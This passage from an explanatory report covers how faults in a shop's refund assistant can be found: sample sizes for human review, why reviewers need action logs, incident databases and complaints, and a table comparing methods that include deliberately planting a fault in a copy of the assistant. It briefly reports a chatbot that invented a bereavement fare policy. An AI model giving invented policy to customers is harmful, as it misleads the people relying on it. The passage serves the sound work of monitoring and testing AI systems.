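People can correct the verdicts as well. Suppose the shop's counter staff read a random sample of the assistant's conversations, 1 per cent of which involve a present that the assistant mishandles. If p is that share and n is the number of conversations they read, then:

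chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make this chance 95 per cent, they need:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) = log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting a fault that occurs in one conversation per hundred, people must read 299 conversations, which takes about 15 hours at three minutes each. If a fault occurs in a small proportion p of conversations, the number they must read is close to 3/p, so a fault in one conversation per thousand requires about 3,000 conversations and 150 hours. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003 per cent for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. For the same chance of meeting a fault that rare, people would have to read about 100,000 conversations, which explains the appeal of automatic graders.

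The calculation assumes that the staff recognise every mishandled present. If they notice only 80 per cent, the effective share is 0.8 per cent and they need to read 373 conversations. If the managers tell them to check only whether the assistant followed the policy, they may notice none, however many conversations they read. The managers should therefore ask them to check whether the assistant did what the shop would want. The staff should also read conversations that the automatic judge has passed, since a shared mistake would be found there.

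Human readers also need the right records. In an earlier experiment that Shin describes, nine people read only the text of 29 sessions and judged whether an AI had followed its instructions. The majority failed to identify any session in which it had. A tenth person, who could also see the log of the AI's actions, came much closer to the true number of such sessions. Staff who read only the refund assistant's chats would likewise miss the second payments in the payment log.

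### Complaints and incidents

Incident reports can reveal faults without a test or a sample, because the people affected notice them. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in the previous year, according to Petrova and Burden. In one case, Air Canada was held legally liable after its chatbot invented a bereavement fare policy. A judge checking the chatbot's answers against the airline's real fare rules could have caught that fault. Reports are more valuable when no written rule covers the case, because a complaint can be the first sign that a rule is missing.

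A complaint arrives only after somebody has suffered the harm. Suppose the shop has 1,000 refund conversations a week, 10 of them involve a mishandled present, and 1 in 20 of those customers complains. On average, the first complaint arrives after two weeks, when the assistant has mishandled 20 presents. Staff who had read 299 conversations in the first week would probably have found the problem sooner.

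Reports also miss faults that customers don't notice or don't mind. A customer who gets too large a refund has little reason to report it. The shop can't tell how common a fault is from the number of complaints unless it knows what share of affected customers complain.

### Which methods would find the returned kettle

The fault in the refund assistant shows up only if someone returns a gift and somebody objects to the payment going to the brother's card.

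| Method | Does a gift return occur? | Does anything reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with conflicting values | Perhaps, for a pair such as discretion and accuracy | Only if assistants or judges disagree |
| Scenarios that counter staff write | Very probably | Yes, if the staff also write the expected results |
| A different kind of judge with the same policy | No | No |
| A fault planted by counter staff | Only if the tests happen to include one | Yes, when the staff reveal a planted gift fault that the tests missed |
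| A random sample graded using the policy | Yes | No |
| A random sample that counter staff read | Yes, if it is large enough | Yes |
| Complaints | Yes | Yes, if someone looks beyond the policy |

Scenarios in which values conflict might reveal the gap if the shop tried them on several assistants. One might refund the brother's card and another might offer store credit, and the difference would prompt someone to ask what the shop wants. But if the engineers had pasted the policy into every assistant's instructions, all of them might refund the card, leaving no difference to prompt the question.

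Who chooses a planted fault matters more than the test. Suppose the shop asked someone on the counter staff to make a copy of the assistant behave badly, without showing them the policy or the scenarios. They might well make it refund the buyer of a present. The altered assistant would pass the usual tests. When the staff member explained the change, the engineers would learn that the tests don't cover presents, and might then notice that the original assistant also refunds the buyer.

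A complaint from the woman or her brother would also reveal the fault, unless the shop used the policy to decide which complaints were valid.
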